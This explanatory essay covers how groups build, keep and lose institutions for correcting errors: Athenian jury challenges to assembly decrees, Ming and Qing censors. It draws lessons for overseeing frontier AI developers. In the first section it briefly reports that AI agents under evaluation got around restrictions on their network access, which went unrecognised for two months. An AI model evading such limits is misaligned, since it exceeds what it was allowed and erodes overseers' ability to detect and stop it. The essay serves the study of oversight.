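# How institutions for correcting collective errors are founded, sustained and lost, with lessons for overseeing AI

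## What is an institution for correction, and what must it do to work?

An institution for correction is a standing arrangement by which a group finds, judges and reverses its own mistakes. Courts of appeal and bank supervisors are examples. In each, a person or body (the checker) looks for errors in the decisions or work of another (the party checked) and reports or rules on them. A crowd that storms a palace may reverse a bad policy, but it is not a standing arrangement, because nobody can rely on it to correct the next mistake.

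People have built such institutions since antiquity, and governments and companies are now deciding who should check the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, define control over such systems as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it and stop the action in time to change the outcome. These people must also answer for failing to use that capacity. At present, they argue, different parties hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and no structure connects them. They also say that none of these conditions is peculiar to AI, which is why older institutions are worth examining.

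Calling something a mistake implies a standard for judging it. A bridge should stay up, but there may be no such standard for a tax policy. Horn (2025), in *Before and After Epistemic Democracy*, argues that public policies are not correct or incorrect apart from what voters want, so an election records voters' wishes rather than tracking a truth. Under a modest definition that avoids most of this dispute, a group makes a mistake when it does something it would reject by its own standards if it had better information or more time to think.

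### Correcting subordinates and correcting rulers

A manager who finds an error in a clerk's ledger can order the clerk to fix it. Even a dictator wants this kind of checking, at least to stop tax collectors from stealing. Correcting people in power is harder, because they may control the checker's job, budget and access to files. An internal audit department can catch every padded expense claim in a company and still have no way to question the chief executive's disastrous merger.

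Independence is the degree to which the checker's appointment, pay, information and tenure are outside the control of the party being checked. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose testing it by asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension. They point to NASA, the American space agency, which has a separate team check any software whose failure could kill astronauts. That team has its own managers, budget and engineers, on the reasoning that any one of these separations would be too weak alone.

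### Five steps

For a group to correct an error, someone has to notice it and report it to a body that can act. That body has to judge whether it was an error. If it was, someone has to remedy it, and the group has to remember the lesson or it will make the same mistake again.

Correction can go wrong at any of these points. Between May and July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, got around the restrictions on their network access. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May, Rosenbacke and colleagues report, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July, so judgement came two months after noticing. Whether people report a problem depends heavily on what happens to those who do. On a Toyota production line, any worker may pull a cord that stops the factory, and the cord is useful because nobody may punish the worker for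 pulling it.

A sound judgement can also have little effect outside the institution that makes it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay on how Americans governed earlier inventions, traces the history of the polygraph, or "lie detector", in the twentieth century. A federal court refused to admit its results in a murder case of the 1920s, and scientists repeatedly backed the courts' doubts. But the courts' remedy applied only to trials. A 1983 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, estimated that more than a million tests a year were still taking place for hiring purposes outside the federal government. The lessons of error were remembered better in fingerprint analysis, according to the same essay. After well-publicised mistakes, expert panels re-examined the method's scientific basis and changed how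 practitioners train.

Because the steps form a chain, their success rates multiply. Suppose each step succeeds 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones have succeeded. The share of errors that pass through all five is then

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59,

so the group fully corrects about 59% of its errors, even though an inspector who visited any single office would find it doing well. Now let one step fall to 30% while the other four stay at 90%. The product drops to about 0.20, and it makes no difference which step has failed. Making the four healthy steps perfect would lift the total only to 30%. Bringing the weak one back to 90% would triple it. A reformer who hires more inspectors when the real trouble is that nobody acts on inspections will therefore get very little for the money.

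These figures are invented, and multiplying them leaves out how real steps affect one another. An engineer whose last ten warnings led to nothing may not write another. In that case, a weak remedy also lowers the rate of reporting, and the total falls below 20%.

### When a second checker helps

Adding a second reviewer reduces the number of missed errors only if the second catches some that the first misses. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of errors. If their misses are statistically independent, meaning that one reviewer missing an error doesn't change the chance that the other will, both miss the same error only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If they have exactly the same blind spots, the second reviewer catches nothing that the first missed, and together they still miss 10%.

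Most real pairs of reviewers probably fall somewhere between these two cases. Suppose 5% of errors are of a kind neither reviewer can see, and each reviewer independently misses another 5%, for an individual total of 10%. Together they miss a little over 5%. Nearly all of these are errors of the kind neither can see, and a third or fourth reviewer with the same training would not catch them either.

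A group can be independent of the party it checks without being statistically independent, and the reverse is also possible. An auditor whom the client can neither hire nor fire may still have learned the same methods, from the same textbooks, as the accountants who prepared the books. The jury theorems that descend from the work of the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet hold that a majority is more likely to be right than wrong, but, as Horn explains, only if the voters are numerous, competent, sincere, unbiased and independent. Random errors cancel out across a large electorate, but a book review from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, cites evidence that poorly informed voters tend to err in the same direction, which prevents their errors from cancelling out. The same concern about shared errors applies to AI systems that check other AI systems.

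### Popper's test

Karl Popper made the best-known philosophical case for judging institutions by their capacity for correction. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, Popper (1945) proposed asking how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. He thought political thinkers since Plato had been wrong to ask who should rule. The natural answers, such as the best, the wisest or the people, settle little, because even those who give them admit that rulers are not always good or wise.

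Popper argues that basing government on the right of some person or group to rule leads to a paradox. If a majority votes for a tyrant, a believer in majority rule must both accept the tyrant, because the majority chose one, and resist, because the majority no longer rules. Likewise, the wisest ruler might wisely decide that someone else should govern. Popper also makes the empirical point that no power has ever gone wholly unchecked, since even a tyrant needs secret police and hangmen and has to keep them content. Control of rulers therefore cannot be dismissed as impossible in principle, and how far it extends depends on how government is arranged.

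Popper then sorted governments into those that the ruled can remove without bloodshed, for example by an election, and those that they can remove only by a successful revolution, which in most cases means never. He called the first kind democracies and the second tyrannies, and said he would not quarrel with anyone who preferred other labels. He did not claim that majorities are wise. In *From the archives*, an article for *The Economist*, Popper (1988) called dismissal by majority vote a "very imperfect procedure", though the best anyone has invented so far. He cared most that people can undo what they have done, so he preferred a bad policy in a democracy, as long as people can work peacefully to change it, to submission to a tyrant, however benevolent.

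He applied the same idea to policies as well as rulers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Karl Popper* describes his "piecemeal social engineering", in which reformers change one institution at a time, watch the effects and adjust, because changing everything at once makes it too difficult to tell which change caused which result. For similar reasons he favoured two-party systems over coalitions, where voters find it hard to tell whom to blame. The encyclopedia notes that he overlooked how often American parties share power between president and Congress, which also makes it hard to assign blame. He also thought that institutions, like fortresses, "must be well designed *and* manned."

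A serious objection is that the power to remove rulers corrects mistakes only if those who hold it can tell a mistake from bad luck. Achen and Bartels (2016), in *Democracy for realists*, argue that voters often cannot. They find that American voters punish the party in power for droughts and floods, and estimate that such weather lost Al Gore seven states in the 2000 presidential election. Voters do respond to the economy, but almost entirely to income growth in the months just before the election rather than over the whole term.

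The evidence is weaker for their most famous example, that shark attacks off New Jersey in 1916 cost President Woodrow Wilson votes. Fowler and Hall (2018), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, examined every fatal attack in US history and county election returns from 1872 to 2012 and found no systematic effect. Achen and Bartels (2018) replied that they had never claimed that shark attacks sway elections in general. The findings on weather and the economy are enough to support the objection without this example.

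Popper had already granted that voters often misjudge, so their mistakes don't undermine his minimal claim that a bloodless way to remove governments is better than none. They do more to weaken his hope that a party which loses an election will examine its ideas and improve, because a party that loses office over a drought has learned nothing about its policies. Elections give voters a powerful remedy, but voters' judgement is rather poor, which is a reason to want courts, auditors and inspectors as well.

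### Four ways to fail

Capture happens when a checker comes to serve the interests of the party it checks. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) quotes an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president to leave the Interstate Commerce Commission alone, because such a commission would take the railroads' view more as it grew older. The book's definition of capture is stricter than the everyday one. It requires that regulation turn away from the public interest consistently or repeatedly, and "by the intent and action of the industry itself" (quoted in The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*). In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter concedes that the public interest is hard to define and suggests inferring it from the laws a legislature has passed. Capture also comes in degrees, and Moss and Carpenter reject the older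 view that powerful firms always control their regulators completely.

An institution drifts when its rules stay the same while its practice or surroundings change, so that it no longer does its job. If a legislature never raises a maximum fine of $10,000, the fine loses half its real value in about 23 years at 3% annual inflation. *Reassessing Policy Drift* (Waddan, Béland and Rocco, 2015) describes how such inaction can slowly weaken a social programme, and notes that scholars find drift hard to study because there is so little to see. Researchers disagree about why institutions drift.

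Abolition is the open removal of an institution, or of the powers or people it needs to work. In March 1933 the German parliament voted to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it. Popper, with such votes in mind, concluded only that no protection against tyranny is foolproof.

Overcorrection is the harm a checker does by blocking or punishing what was not a mistake. After 1945 the American system of nuclear secrecy cut off legitimate research, as Issues in Science and Technology recounts, and officials used it against their critics. Suppose each of the two reviewers in the earlier example has a veto and wrongly rejects 10% of sound work. Together they catch 99% of errors, but if their wrong rejections are independent, they also reject 19% of sound work. People also adapt to scrutiny. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients.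 A hospital can expect this if it judges surgeons by outcomes and ignores how they made their decisions.

### What case histories can show

The historical cases that follow, from the courts of ancient Athens to government watchdogs in 2026, were chosen because their records show founding, upkeep and failure. Such cases can show that something is possible. For example, one ruler who tolerated a checker is enough to disprove the claim that no ruler ever does. The order of events in a case also often reveals the step at which correction broke down. Because the cases are not a random sample, we cannot use them to estimate how often institutions of a given design succeed.

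One reason is that long-lived institutions leave more records. A court that sat for two centuries leaves speeches and verdicts, while a board of inspectors that a king dismissed in its second year may leave nothing. Spectacular failures also leave records, because disasters lead to inquiries. The institutions most likely to be forgotten are those that performed neither well nor badly and closed without attracting attention.

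Causes are also hard to separate. In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large American textile firms had stopped asking for changes to the limits on cotton dust once they complied with them, and inferred that the firms now valued the limits as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule may last for other reasons, such as inertia, public support, or the many points at which American politics can block a change. They also reject Olney's letter as proof that the railroads captured their commission, though scholars have cited it as such for decades, because it records only a prediction by a lawyer with a stake in the matter, not what the commissioners went on to do. Comparing several cases helps somewhat, since a cause that explains only one of them becomes more doubtful.

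The hardest problem is that a corrected error often leaves no trace. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, although it estimates that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of later damage. Voters do not see the damage that preparedness prevents. Historians have much the same problem. Ten quiet years at a regulator may mean that its inspectors caught every dangerous fault, or that no dangerous fault happened to arise, and historians can tell which only from a record of near misses and reversed decisions.

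## How did Athens let citizens overturn the assembly's own decisions?

Athens was a democracy for most of the time between 508 and 322 BC. Its main decision-making body was an assembly open to every adult male citizen. Women, slaves and resident foreigners had no vote. Six to eight thousand men usually came, and a simple majority decided by show of hands. For most of the first hundred years, nobody could appeal against the assembly's decisions.

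In 427 BC, during a long war with Sparta, the assembly voted to kill all the men of Mytilene, an allied city that had revolted, and to sell the women and children into slavery. A warship set out with the order. By the next day many citizens thought the sentence too harsh, so they held a second meeting and changed it, and the new order arrived just in time to prevent the massacre. *Democratic Collapse and Recovery in Ancient Athens (413–403)* (Carugati and Ober, 2024) traces such episodes to a flaw that went back to the founding of the democracy. No other body could check the assembly's lawmaking, nobody systematically archived its decisions, and no clear rule determined which of two conflicting decisions prevailed. This allowed a majority to reverse a mistake it noticed in time, but also made it just as easy to break a promise the assembly had made.

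Some time between 427 and 415 BC the Athenians introduced the *graphe paranomon*, a suit in which one citizen accused another of having made an unlawful proposal in the assembly. If the court agreed, it cancelled the proposal and punished the man who had made it. *Making direct democracy work* (Lyttkens, Tridimas and Lindgren, 2018) describes the suit as taking over from ostracism, a vote by which the citizens could exile one man a year for ten years. Ostracism removed a politician without a formal hearing, whereas the suit concerned a particular decision and the accused could speak in his defence.

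### The collapses of 411 and 404

In 415 the assembly voted enthusiastically to send a huge expedition to Sicily, and by 413 the enemy had destroyed it. Athens was now short of money, and rich citizens feared the assembly would take whatever it wanted from them, since no procedure could stop it. Supporters of oligarchy, or rule by a small group, began murdering leading democrats. In 411 an emergency board recommended suspending the graphe paranomon, so that nobody could challenge the next proposals as unlawful. Then, at a meeting outside the city where the upper classes were overrepresented, the assembly gave almost complete authority to four hundred oligarchs.

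The Four Hundred lasted about four months. A broader oligarchy of five thousand men replaced them, and democracy was restored by 410. In 406 an Athenian fleet won a battle near the Arginusae islands, but its commanders failed to pick up survivors. The assembly condemned eight generals to death together, without the trial that the law required. One citizen tried to block the decision with a graphe paranomon, but withdrew it when others threatened to prosecute him too. According to Lyttkens and colleagues, the sentence probably left Athens with almost no competent naval commanders.

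Vermeule and Lanni (2013), in *Precautionary Constitutionalism in Ancient Athens*, interpret the city's institutions as precautions against the worst political outcomes. By that standard, the suit that let citizens challenge the assembly's decisions did badly in its early years. In 411 the assembly voted to suspend it, and in 406 an angry crowd blocked its use by threatening the accuser.

Foreign military force played a larger part in the democracy's second collapse. Athens surrendered to Sparta in 404, and the Spartan general Lysander surrounded the assembly with soldiers while it appointed thirty aristocrats to govern. The Thirty executed wealthy citizens and foreigners for their property and drove many others into exile. Democrats defeated them in a civil war, and in 403 the restored democracy declared an amnesty and began revising its rules.

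### Separating laws from decrees

Between 403 and 399 the Athenians finished collecting and republishing their laws, a job they had begun in 410. They also distinguished a law (*nomos*), which was permanent and applied to everyone, from a decree (*psephisma*), which dealt with a particular person or situation or lasted for a limited time. One of the new laws, quoted by the historian Canevaro in *Athenian Constitutionalism*, provided that no decree of the assembly or its agenda-setting council should have more authority than a law. A decree suspending the graphe paranomon, like the one of 411, would now presumably have been unlawful.

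The assembly could still pass decrees, but the power to enact laws moved to bodies of citizens called *nomothetai*, or lawmakers. The assembly first had to vote to allow new proposals. The proposer then posted his text at a public monument, and officials had it read aloud at several meetings. After that, the lawmakers met to accept or reject it, and any existing law that contradicted it had to be repealed. Historians disagree about who the lawmakers were. Some think they were jurors. Others think they were the assembly meeting under another name, in which case the reform slowed lawmaking but left the decision with the same people.

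The Athenians seem to have followed the new rules. In *The Twilight of Nomothesia*, Canevaro (2011) counts nine surviving inscriptions of laws from the period, and the lawmakers enacted every one whose enacting body can be identified. He finds no inscription that clearly shows the assembly passing a permanent general rule as a decree.

### The suit, step by step

Athens had no public prosecutors, so a graphe paranomon began with a private citizen. By swearing in the assembly that he would bring the suit, he stopped the measure from taking effect until a court had ruled. He also had to put the charge in writing and name the laws that the decree contradicted. He could swear the oath before or after the final vote. Carawan's *The Arginousai Trial and «Judicial Review»* discusses a case, described by the orator Demosthenes, in which a politician named Androtion challenged a proposal just after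 a preliminary vote had clearly favoured it.

The case went to a jury of at least 501. Each year officials drew lots to choose 6,000 men from the citizens over 30 who had volunteered, and these men swore an oath. On the morning of a trial, officials drew lots again to decide which of the men who had turned up would serve, and in which court, so nobody could know in advance whom to bribe. There was no professional judge. The jurors heard both sides and voted by secret ballot, without discussing the case among themselves.

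If the accuser won, the court annulled the decree and set a penalty for the man who had proposed it. This was sometimes a token fine and sometimes one so large that he remained in debt to the state for life. After a third conviction, he lost his political rights. He was personally liable for only a year after making the proposal, but a citizen could ask a court to annul the decree itself at any time.

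The accuser also took a risk. If he won less than a fifth of the votes (fewer than 101 on a jury of 501), he had to pay 1,000 drachmas and could not bring such a suit again. A worker earned between 1.5 and 2.5 drachmas a day, so the fine equaled at least 400 days' wages. An accuser who dropped his case paid the same fine, which made it expensive to sue just to delay a decree.

The jurors came from the same citizen body as the assembly, so a prejudice that most Athenians shared would probably have influenced both votes. The courts were better placed to catch mistakes caused by haste or pressure. The assembly got through several items in half a day, and its presiding officials judged the show of hands by eye. A court often spent a whole day on one case, the speakers had time to prepare, and officials counted the ballots. The minimum age for jurors also excluded about a third of citizens.

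The Athenians justified the suit by holding that the people were never wrong. If the assembly had made a bad decision, someone must have misled it, and that person deserved punishment. This let the citizens reverse themselves without admitting fault, but it put all the blame for a collective mistake on one adviser. Politicians often seem to have preferred to let someone else present their proposals. The court could punish a man for advice that merely turned out badly, so the rule also encouraged overcorrection and may have kept some capable people out of politics.

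Citizens could bring a similar suit, the *graphe nomon me epitedeion theinai*, against anyone who had carried an "unsuitable" law, which Canevaro takes to mean one passed by the wrong procedure or in conflict with an existing law that nobody had repealed. Only six cases are known. The courts also checked officials' fitness before they took office and their conduct at the end of their term. This work was routine, since about 1,200 men held office each year, most of them chosen by lot. It was also easier than correcting the assembly, because officials were the citizens' subordinates.

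### A weapon between politicians?

Historians know of 35 uses of the graphe paranomon between 403 and 322. They also know the subject of 666 of the assembly's decrees from almost the same period. Lyttkens and colleagues compare the two, using counts by the historian Mogens Herman Hansen:

| Subject | Known decrees | Known suits |
|---|---|---|
| Honours and grants of citizenship | 362 | 18 |
| War and foreign policy | 192 | 4 |
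| Finance and public works | 17 | 5 |
| Religion and festivals | 35 | 0 |
| Other | 60 | 8 |

The 35 suits are certainly a small fraction of the total. Hansen thinks juries may have heard about one a month, from which Lyttkens and colleagues estimate roughly 800 over the period. The assembly passed perhaps 30,000 decrees in that time, so if both guesses are right, citizens challenged about one decree in 40. The proportions in the table are less reliable because the decrees and suits survive in different kinds of sources. Most of the decrees survive on stone, and a man whom the assembly had honoured had good reason to get the honour inscribed. Nearly all the suits survive in literary texts, which later copyists may have chosen for their clashes of personality.

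Even so, half the known cases, oddly, concern crowns, statues and votes of thanks. Hansen attributes this to rivalry between groups of politicians, who often refused to accept defeat in the assembly and tried again in court. The historian James Headlam made much the same point in 1891, arguing that Athenians prosecuted their opponents because they had no party elections in which to beat them. Hansen also believes that most political leaders had to defend a proposal in court at least once in their careers.

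Lyttkens and colleagues accept that politicians used the suit against each other, but they think this had the benefit of making policy change less from one meeting to the next. Most citizens, they suggest, cared little whether a particular benefactor got a crown, so a jury hearing such a case in effect voted on the reputations of the politicians involved, and the verdict showed who had more support. Suppose that 51% of the year's 6,000 jurors prefer politician A to politician B, and that each juror votes for the man he prefers. A random jury of 501 will then side with A 68% of the time. If A's support is 60%, he will lose only about once in 900,000 trials. After a few cases, politicians would have known who could carry the courts that year. Someone without that support had little reason to push a controversial decree through the assembly, because his rival could have it struck down.

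By the same arithmetic, the fine for weak accusations probably did little to restrain established politicians. An accuser backed by only 30% of the jury pool could expect about 150 votes, and the chance of his getting fewer than 101 was below one in a million. The fine would have deterred cranks and men with almost no following.

If jurors voted for the man they preferred, however, the verdict showed which politician was more popular, not whether the decree was a mistake. A popular leader's bad policy would have survived as easily as a good one. The suit might then have made Athenian politics steadier without making the assembly's decisions much better.

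Some evidence suggests that jurors did more than choose between personalities. The classicist Harvey Yunis found that accusers argued both that a decree broke the law and that it was bad for the city, and concluded that they needed both arguments to win. Mark Sundahl, a scholar of Athenian law, collected the arguments that rested on laws read out in court and found that most concerned faulty procedure or small conflicts with existing laws. Speakers would have had little reason to raise such details if jurors ignored them. But Sundahl also thought that the laws were often too vague to bind a jury tightly.

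Carugati, Calvert and Weingast (2023), in *Judicial Review by the People Themselves*, ask how a system of lay juries avoided being unpredictable or partisan. A slightly different crowd of jurors might reverse an important policy, and if poor jurors regularly sided with the poor against the rich, the rich might try to overthrow the democracy again. In their formal model, the design of the courts and broad agreement among citizens on how to govern together limited both dangers. Such a model can show that amateur juries need not be erratic, but not that Athenian juries were steady for these reasons. The agreement among citizens is also harder to observe than the rules of the courts.

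The best historical support for the favourable view is that the democracy did not collapse again until Macedon conquered the city in 322. In the eighty years before that, it survived serious military defeats, including one by Macedon in 338, and the continued dislike of many rich Athenians. Carugati and Ober give much of the credit to the reforms. But the earlier democracy had lasted almost a century without them, and the Thirty had given Athenians a strong reason to distrust oligarchy. The reforms probably helped, but we cannot tell how much from the history of one city.

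### Did the suit limit popular rule?

Canevaro compares the arrangement to Odysseus having himself tied to the mast before he heard the sirens. The citizens used their power to limit what they could do later, and the courts enforced the limit. On this view, Athens had a form of judicial review, in which a court tests new measures against higher rules.

The ancient historian Paul Cartledge doubts that the modern term "judicial review" fits, because Athens had no separation of powers and no supreme court. Ordinary citizens sat both in the assembly and on the juries. The political theorist Daniela Cammack has suggested that the juries represented popular rule better than the assembly did, since political leaders dominated the assembly's debates. In a paper summarised by Legal History Blog's *Lanni on Judicial Review and the Athenian 'Constitution'* (2010), the legal historian Adriaan Lanni finds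 that accusers consistently presented the measure they were attacking as a threat to democratic lawmaking or to the courts. She concludes that the suits protected how the people made decisions rather than imposing values on them from outside.

Much of this disagreement fades if we distinguish the citizens as a whole from the few thousand who attended on a given day. The suit limited what one meeting could do and left the final decision to other citizens, who could cancel a decree but not write a new one. Athenians who had lived through 411 had good reason to see the suit as part of democracy, because the oligarchs had to remove it before they could abolish the rest. One surviving speech equates abolishing the suit with abolishing the democracy.

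This check was still weaker than a modern constitutional court against a strong and lasting majority. The jurors had no tenure or legal training and did not have to follow earlier verdicts, so such a majority would eventually get its way in court too.

### The end of the system

In 322 Antipater, the ruler of Macedon, defeated a Greek revolt that Athens had helped to lead. Under the settlement he imposed, only men who owned at least 2,000 drachmas kept full citizen rights. About 9,000 qualified, out of perhaps 30,000. The courts could no longer work as before. Jurors had to be at least 30, so if a third of the 9,000 were younger, filling the annual panel of 6,000 would have taken every eligible man in the city. Canevaro thinks that the new government either repealed the two suits or stopped using them. The separate procedure for making laws also ended. An inscription from 320 shows that the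 assembly gave certain officials permanent new duties in the port of Piraeus by ordinary decree. Before 322 this would have required a law.

After a brief return to democracy in 318, Macedon put an Athenian, Demetrius of Phalerum, in charge of the city for ten years. Under him, a board of "law guardians" sat in the assembly and, according to several ancient reference works, stopped it from voting on anything unlawful or harmful. A few officials could now prevent votes on proposals that any citizen could once have challenged before a jury. At least one modern scholar doubts that the guardians had this power, but Canevaro argues that the sources supporting it are better.

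In 307 a Macedonian prince, Demetrius Poliorcetes, drove out this regime and declared Athens free. The graphe paranomon came back and was soon used against a new measure. A citizen named Sophocles (not the playwright) had made it punishable by death to run a school of philosophy without the permission of the council and assembly. Theophrastus, who had succeeded Aristotle as head of his school, left the city. The next year one of Aristotle's pupils prosecuted Sophocles for making an illegal proposal. The Athenians repealed the measure, fined Sophocles five talents (30,000 drachmas) and invited the philosophers to return.

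The rest of the old system did not return with it. Athens had officials called lawmakers after 307, but Canevaro argues that they only drafted proposals, which the assembly then passed like any other decree. He also thinks the separate suit against unsuitable laws was gone. In 303, after Demetrius Poliorcetes had used a letter to get a supporter's fine cancelled, the assembly forbade citizens to bring it letters from him. It then reversed itself and declared that whatever he commanded was just in the eyes of gods and men. Under the old rules, the lawmakers should have decided on a permanent grant of power like that, although they might not have dared to refuse him either.

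Canevaro argues that the Athenians failed to revive the old procedure because they had forgotten it. Each new regime had probably destroyed some of its predecessor's laws, and Athenians who wanted democracy back restored whatever they remembered as democratic. The evidence is thin, because no inscription of a new permanent law survives from the following century. But when the Athenians next restored democracy, in 287, the lawmakers had not enacted a law for 35 years, so a man who had been just old enough to sit on a jury in 322 was by then 65.

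## Could officials in China and Korea correct the rulers who appointed them?

Nobody in imperial China could outvote the emperor or bring him to trial, whereas Athenians could take a decision of the assembly to a jury. But emperors employed officials whose duties included telling them they were wrong. Historians writing in English call these officials censors, though they had nothing to do with banning books, and their office the Censorate. Their two tasks were impeachment, which meant accusing another official of misconduct, and remonstrance, which meant telling the emperor that a decision was mistaken or that he had neglected a duty.

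Impeachment is useful to any ruler because it helps him control his subordinates, but remonstrance requires him to employ someone to contradict him. Chinese emperors put up with remonstrance partly because Confucian teaching, which supported their claim to rule, held that a good ruler listens to upright advisers.

Dardess (2002), in *Blood and History in China*, counts about 170 of these "speaking officials" under the Ming dynasty (1368–1644). Some were censors, and the rest were supervising secretaries in six Offices of Scrutiny, each of which monitored one of the government's six ministries.

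Governments chose fairly young men of low rank as censors because, as Guy (2021) explains in *Heard on the Wind*, an official who had risen high might come to love his position more than his principles and start to compromise. Men came to the Censorate from other offices and expected to move on, so a censor might well accuse someone who would later have a say in his promotion.

Custom gave censors some protection. They wrote directly to the emperor and could raise any subject, and an emperor who dismissed one looked bad. But no law shielded them, and the men they accused could accuse them in return. The emperor also controlled their appointment, pay and tenure, so they had little independence. Some modern officials can likewise be dismissed by the people they watch.

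*Three Impeachments* (Guy, 2024) describes how Guo Xiu was chosen as a censor in 1686, under the Qing, the dynasty of Manchu conquerors from the north-east that had replaced the Ming. Guo was a district magistrate who had once knocked a military commander's agent into a canal in a dispute over a kickback. His provincial governor recommended him for promotion. The personnel ministry objected that Guo's district owed taxes, but the Kangxi emperor overruled it. Guo then sat an examination with 35 other candidates and apparently finished outside the top twenty. He was selected only because a grand secretary, one of the senior ministers who drafted the emperor's orders, struck two names from the list and proposed Guo as a replacement. Mingzhu, another grand secretary and the most powerful minister at court, took part in that discussion, and Guo accused him of corruption little more than a year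 later.

### The destruction of the Donglin critics

Remonstrance had at least one clear success under the Ming. The Wanli emperor, who reigned from 1573 to 1620, put off naming his eldest son as heir, although the dynasty's written house rules required it. Officials protested for about fifteen years until he angrily gave in in October 1601. Their case was unusually strong because they could cite a written rule.

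In the 1620s a group of critics made a more ambitious attempt. They were named after the Donglin academy, west of Shanghai, whose lecturers taught that a man should act on his moral convictions whatever the consequences. Many of the leading critics were speaking officials. The group's main target was Wei Zhongxian, a eunuch (one of the castrated men who served inside the palace). Wei had won the trust of the Tianqi emperor, who came to the throne in 1620 at fourteen.

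In July 1624 Yang Lian, a deputy head of the Censorate, accused Wei of twenty-four crimes, including several murders. Yang planned to read the charges aloud at a ceremony so that the secluded emperor would hear them. The palace unexpectedly cancelled the ceremony, so he had to submit them in writing.

From then on, his accusation depended on people close to the man he had accused. According to a story that reached Yang from inside the palace, the emperor may never have read the document. Wei knelt beside him, lamenting and recalling his loyal service, and the emperor told him to get up and go. A grand secretary whom Yang had also insulted then drafted the official reply, which kept Wei in his post. About seventy officials wrote in Yang's support and none defended Wei, but only the emperor's opinion counted.

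Yang had also made his charges easier to reject. Huang Zunsu, a censor on the same side, had urged him to leave out rumours about the palace women, because an emperor who could not confirm them would dismiss the well-founded charges too. Yang kept the rumours in. In its second reply, the palace singled out those charges and asked how anyone outside could know about such things.

Two weeks later an official named Wan Jing made a similar accusation. The emperor's guards flogged him and he died within days. By the end of the year Yang and other leading critics had lost their posts. In 1625 Wei's allies tortured a go-between who had helped the Donglin fill government jobs. They then produced a confession saying that Yang and others had taken bribes from a disgraced general. The director of the prison may have written it himself. Dardess counts twelve leading Donglin members whom the regime arrested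 and killed, and a thirteenth who committed suicide.

The Censorate survived the purge but was severely captured, and some of its members helped to carry out the purge. The Donglin had impeached one censor, Cui Chengxiu, for corruption in November 1624. He turned to Wei for protection, got his post back and rose to head the Censorate. Another censor asked for the go-between's arrest, and a third called for the closing of academies where critics met. The regime also tried to settle what later generations would remember by publishing an official history of three old court disputes in 1626, which set out the case against the Donglin. It used the names in this history to decide whom to promote or dismiss.

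The purge ended because the emperor died in September 1627. His half-brother succeeded him and at first gave no sign of what he intended. A few officials tested him by accusing Cui, and then Wei. When he did not punish them, more than a hundred others joined in, and by mid-December both Cui and Wei had hanged themselves. Yang had made many of the same charges three years earlier.

Dardess doubts that Yang expected to win. Yang reportedly told colleagues that he would fail, and Dardess thinks he cared more about how later generations would judge him than about practical politics. If so, his defeat is weak evidence of what a more careful critic might have achieved. But Ye Xianggao, the chief grand secretary, was more careful and also failed. He thought Yang reckless and privately advised the emperor to let Wei retire. The emperor kept Wei, and Ye resigned that August after a crowd of eunuchs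 surrounded his house.

### The emperor who asked for accusations

Guo Xiu fared better sixty years later, mostly because he served a different emperor. During a drought in the early summer of 1687, the Kangxi emperor asked his officials what was wrong with the government. Most assured him that all was well. A junior official at the observatory said that the court was closed to opinions from below. Mingzhu said this could not be true, because the emperor consulted his senior ministers every day.

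That autumn the emperor announced that censors could again base charges on *fengwen*, things "heard on the wind", without having seen a bribe change hands. Guy interprets the announcement as a signal rather than a change in the law. Censors had always been able to use rumour at their own risk, and they could still be impeached if a charge proved false. In 1679 the same emperor had scolded censors for relying on rumour, because he had just removed an earlier chief minister and wanted the accusations against that minister's followers to stop.

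The emperor gave more signals. A few weeks later, when a censor accused a provincial governor of extortion, the emperor praised the censor and ordered his promotion. On 24 February 1688 Guo submitted his first impeachment, which accused Jin Fu, the official in charge of flood works on the Yellow River, of spending millions without controlling the river and of seizing farmland. The emperor asked whether the document mentioned anyone at court who was meddling in river business. Guo said it did not, but about ten days later he submitted another that mentioned such meddling.

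This second impeachment charged Mingzhu with altering the emperor's orders to protect his clients, selling appointments and taking a share of the river money. Guo also alleged that Mingzhu decided who became a censor and which cases each one handled. If so, Mingzhu largely controlled the Censorate, which would help explain why it took a newcomer to say what many in the capital already suspected. According to a later official history, when the emperor asked his calligraphy tutor why nobody had warned him about Mingzhu, the tutor replied, "Who wants to die?"

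The emperor alone decided what happened next, and *Three Impeachments* shows that he treated the two cases differently. He let the court argue about the river for two days, and by the end six officials, two of them censors, had lost their posts. Jin's private secretary died in prison. In Mingzhu's case he ordered no investigation and allowed no discussion. He dismissed four of the five grand secretaries, more than Guo had asked for, and lectured the whole court for failing to speak up. Several days later he declared that he had decided all appointments himself. Without that declaration, Mingzhu's fall might have threatened every official Mingzhu had recommended.

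In 1689 Guo accused three scholars of selling their influence as the emperor's advisers on literature and the arts, and the emperor dismissed them as well. Then one of Mingzhu's protégés accused Guo of coming from a family that had resisted the Manchu conquest. Other complaints followed, and the emperor encouraged Guo to retire. All five of the senior men Guo had brought down were back in office within ten years, but Guo did not return for eleven.

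The impeachment worked, at least for a time. A dominant minister lost his position because a junior official reported him. Guy suspects that the emperor already knew most of what Guo told him, in which case Guo mainly gave him public grounds for acting on it. The episode is much weaker evidence that censors could correct an emperor. Kangxi had relied on Mingzhu for more than a decade and never admitted that this was a mistake, and Guo took care not to call it one. Guo cited the legendary ruler Shun, who had dismissed corrupt ministers inherited from his predecessor, although Kangxi had chosen Mingzhu himself.

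### How remonstrance faded while the office survived

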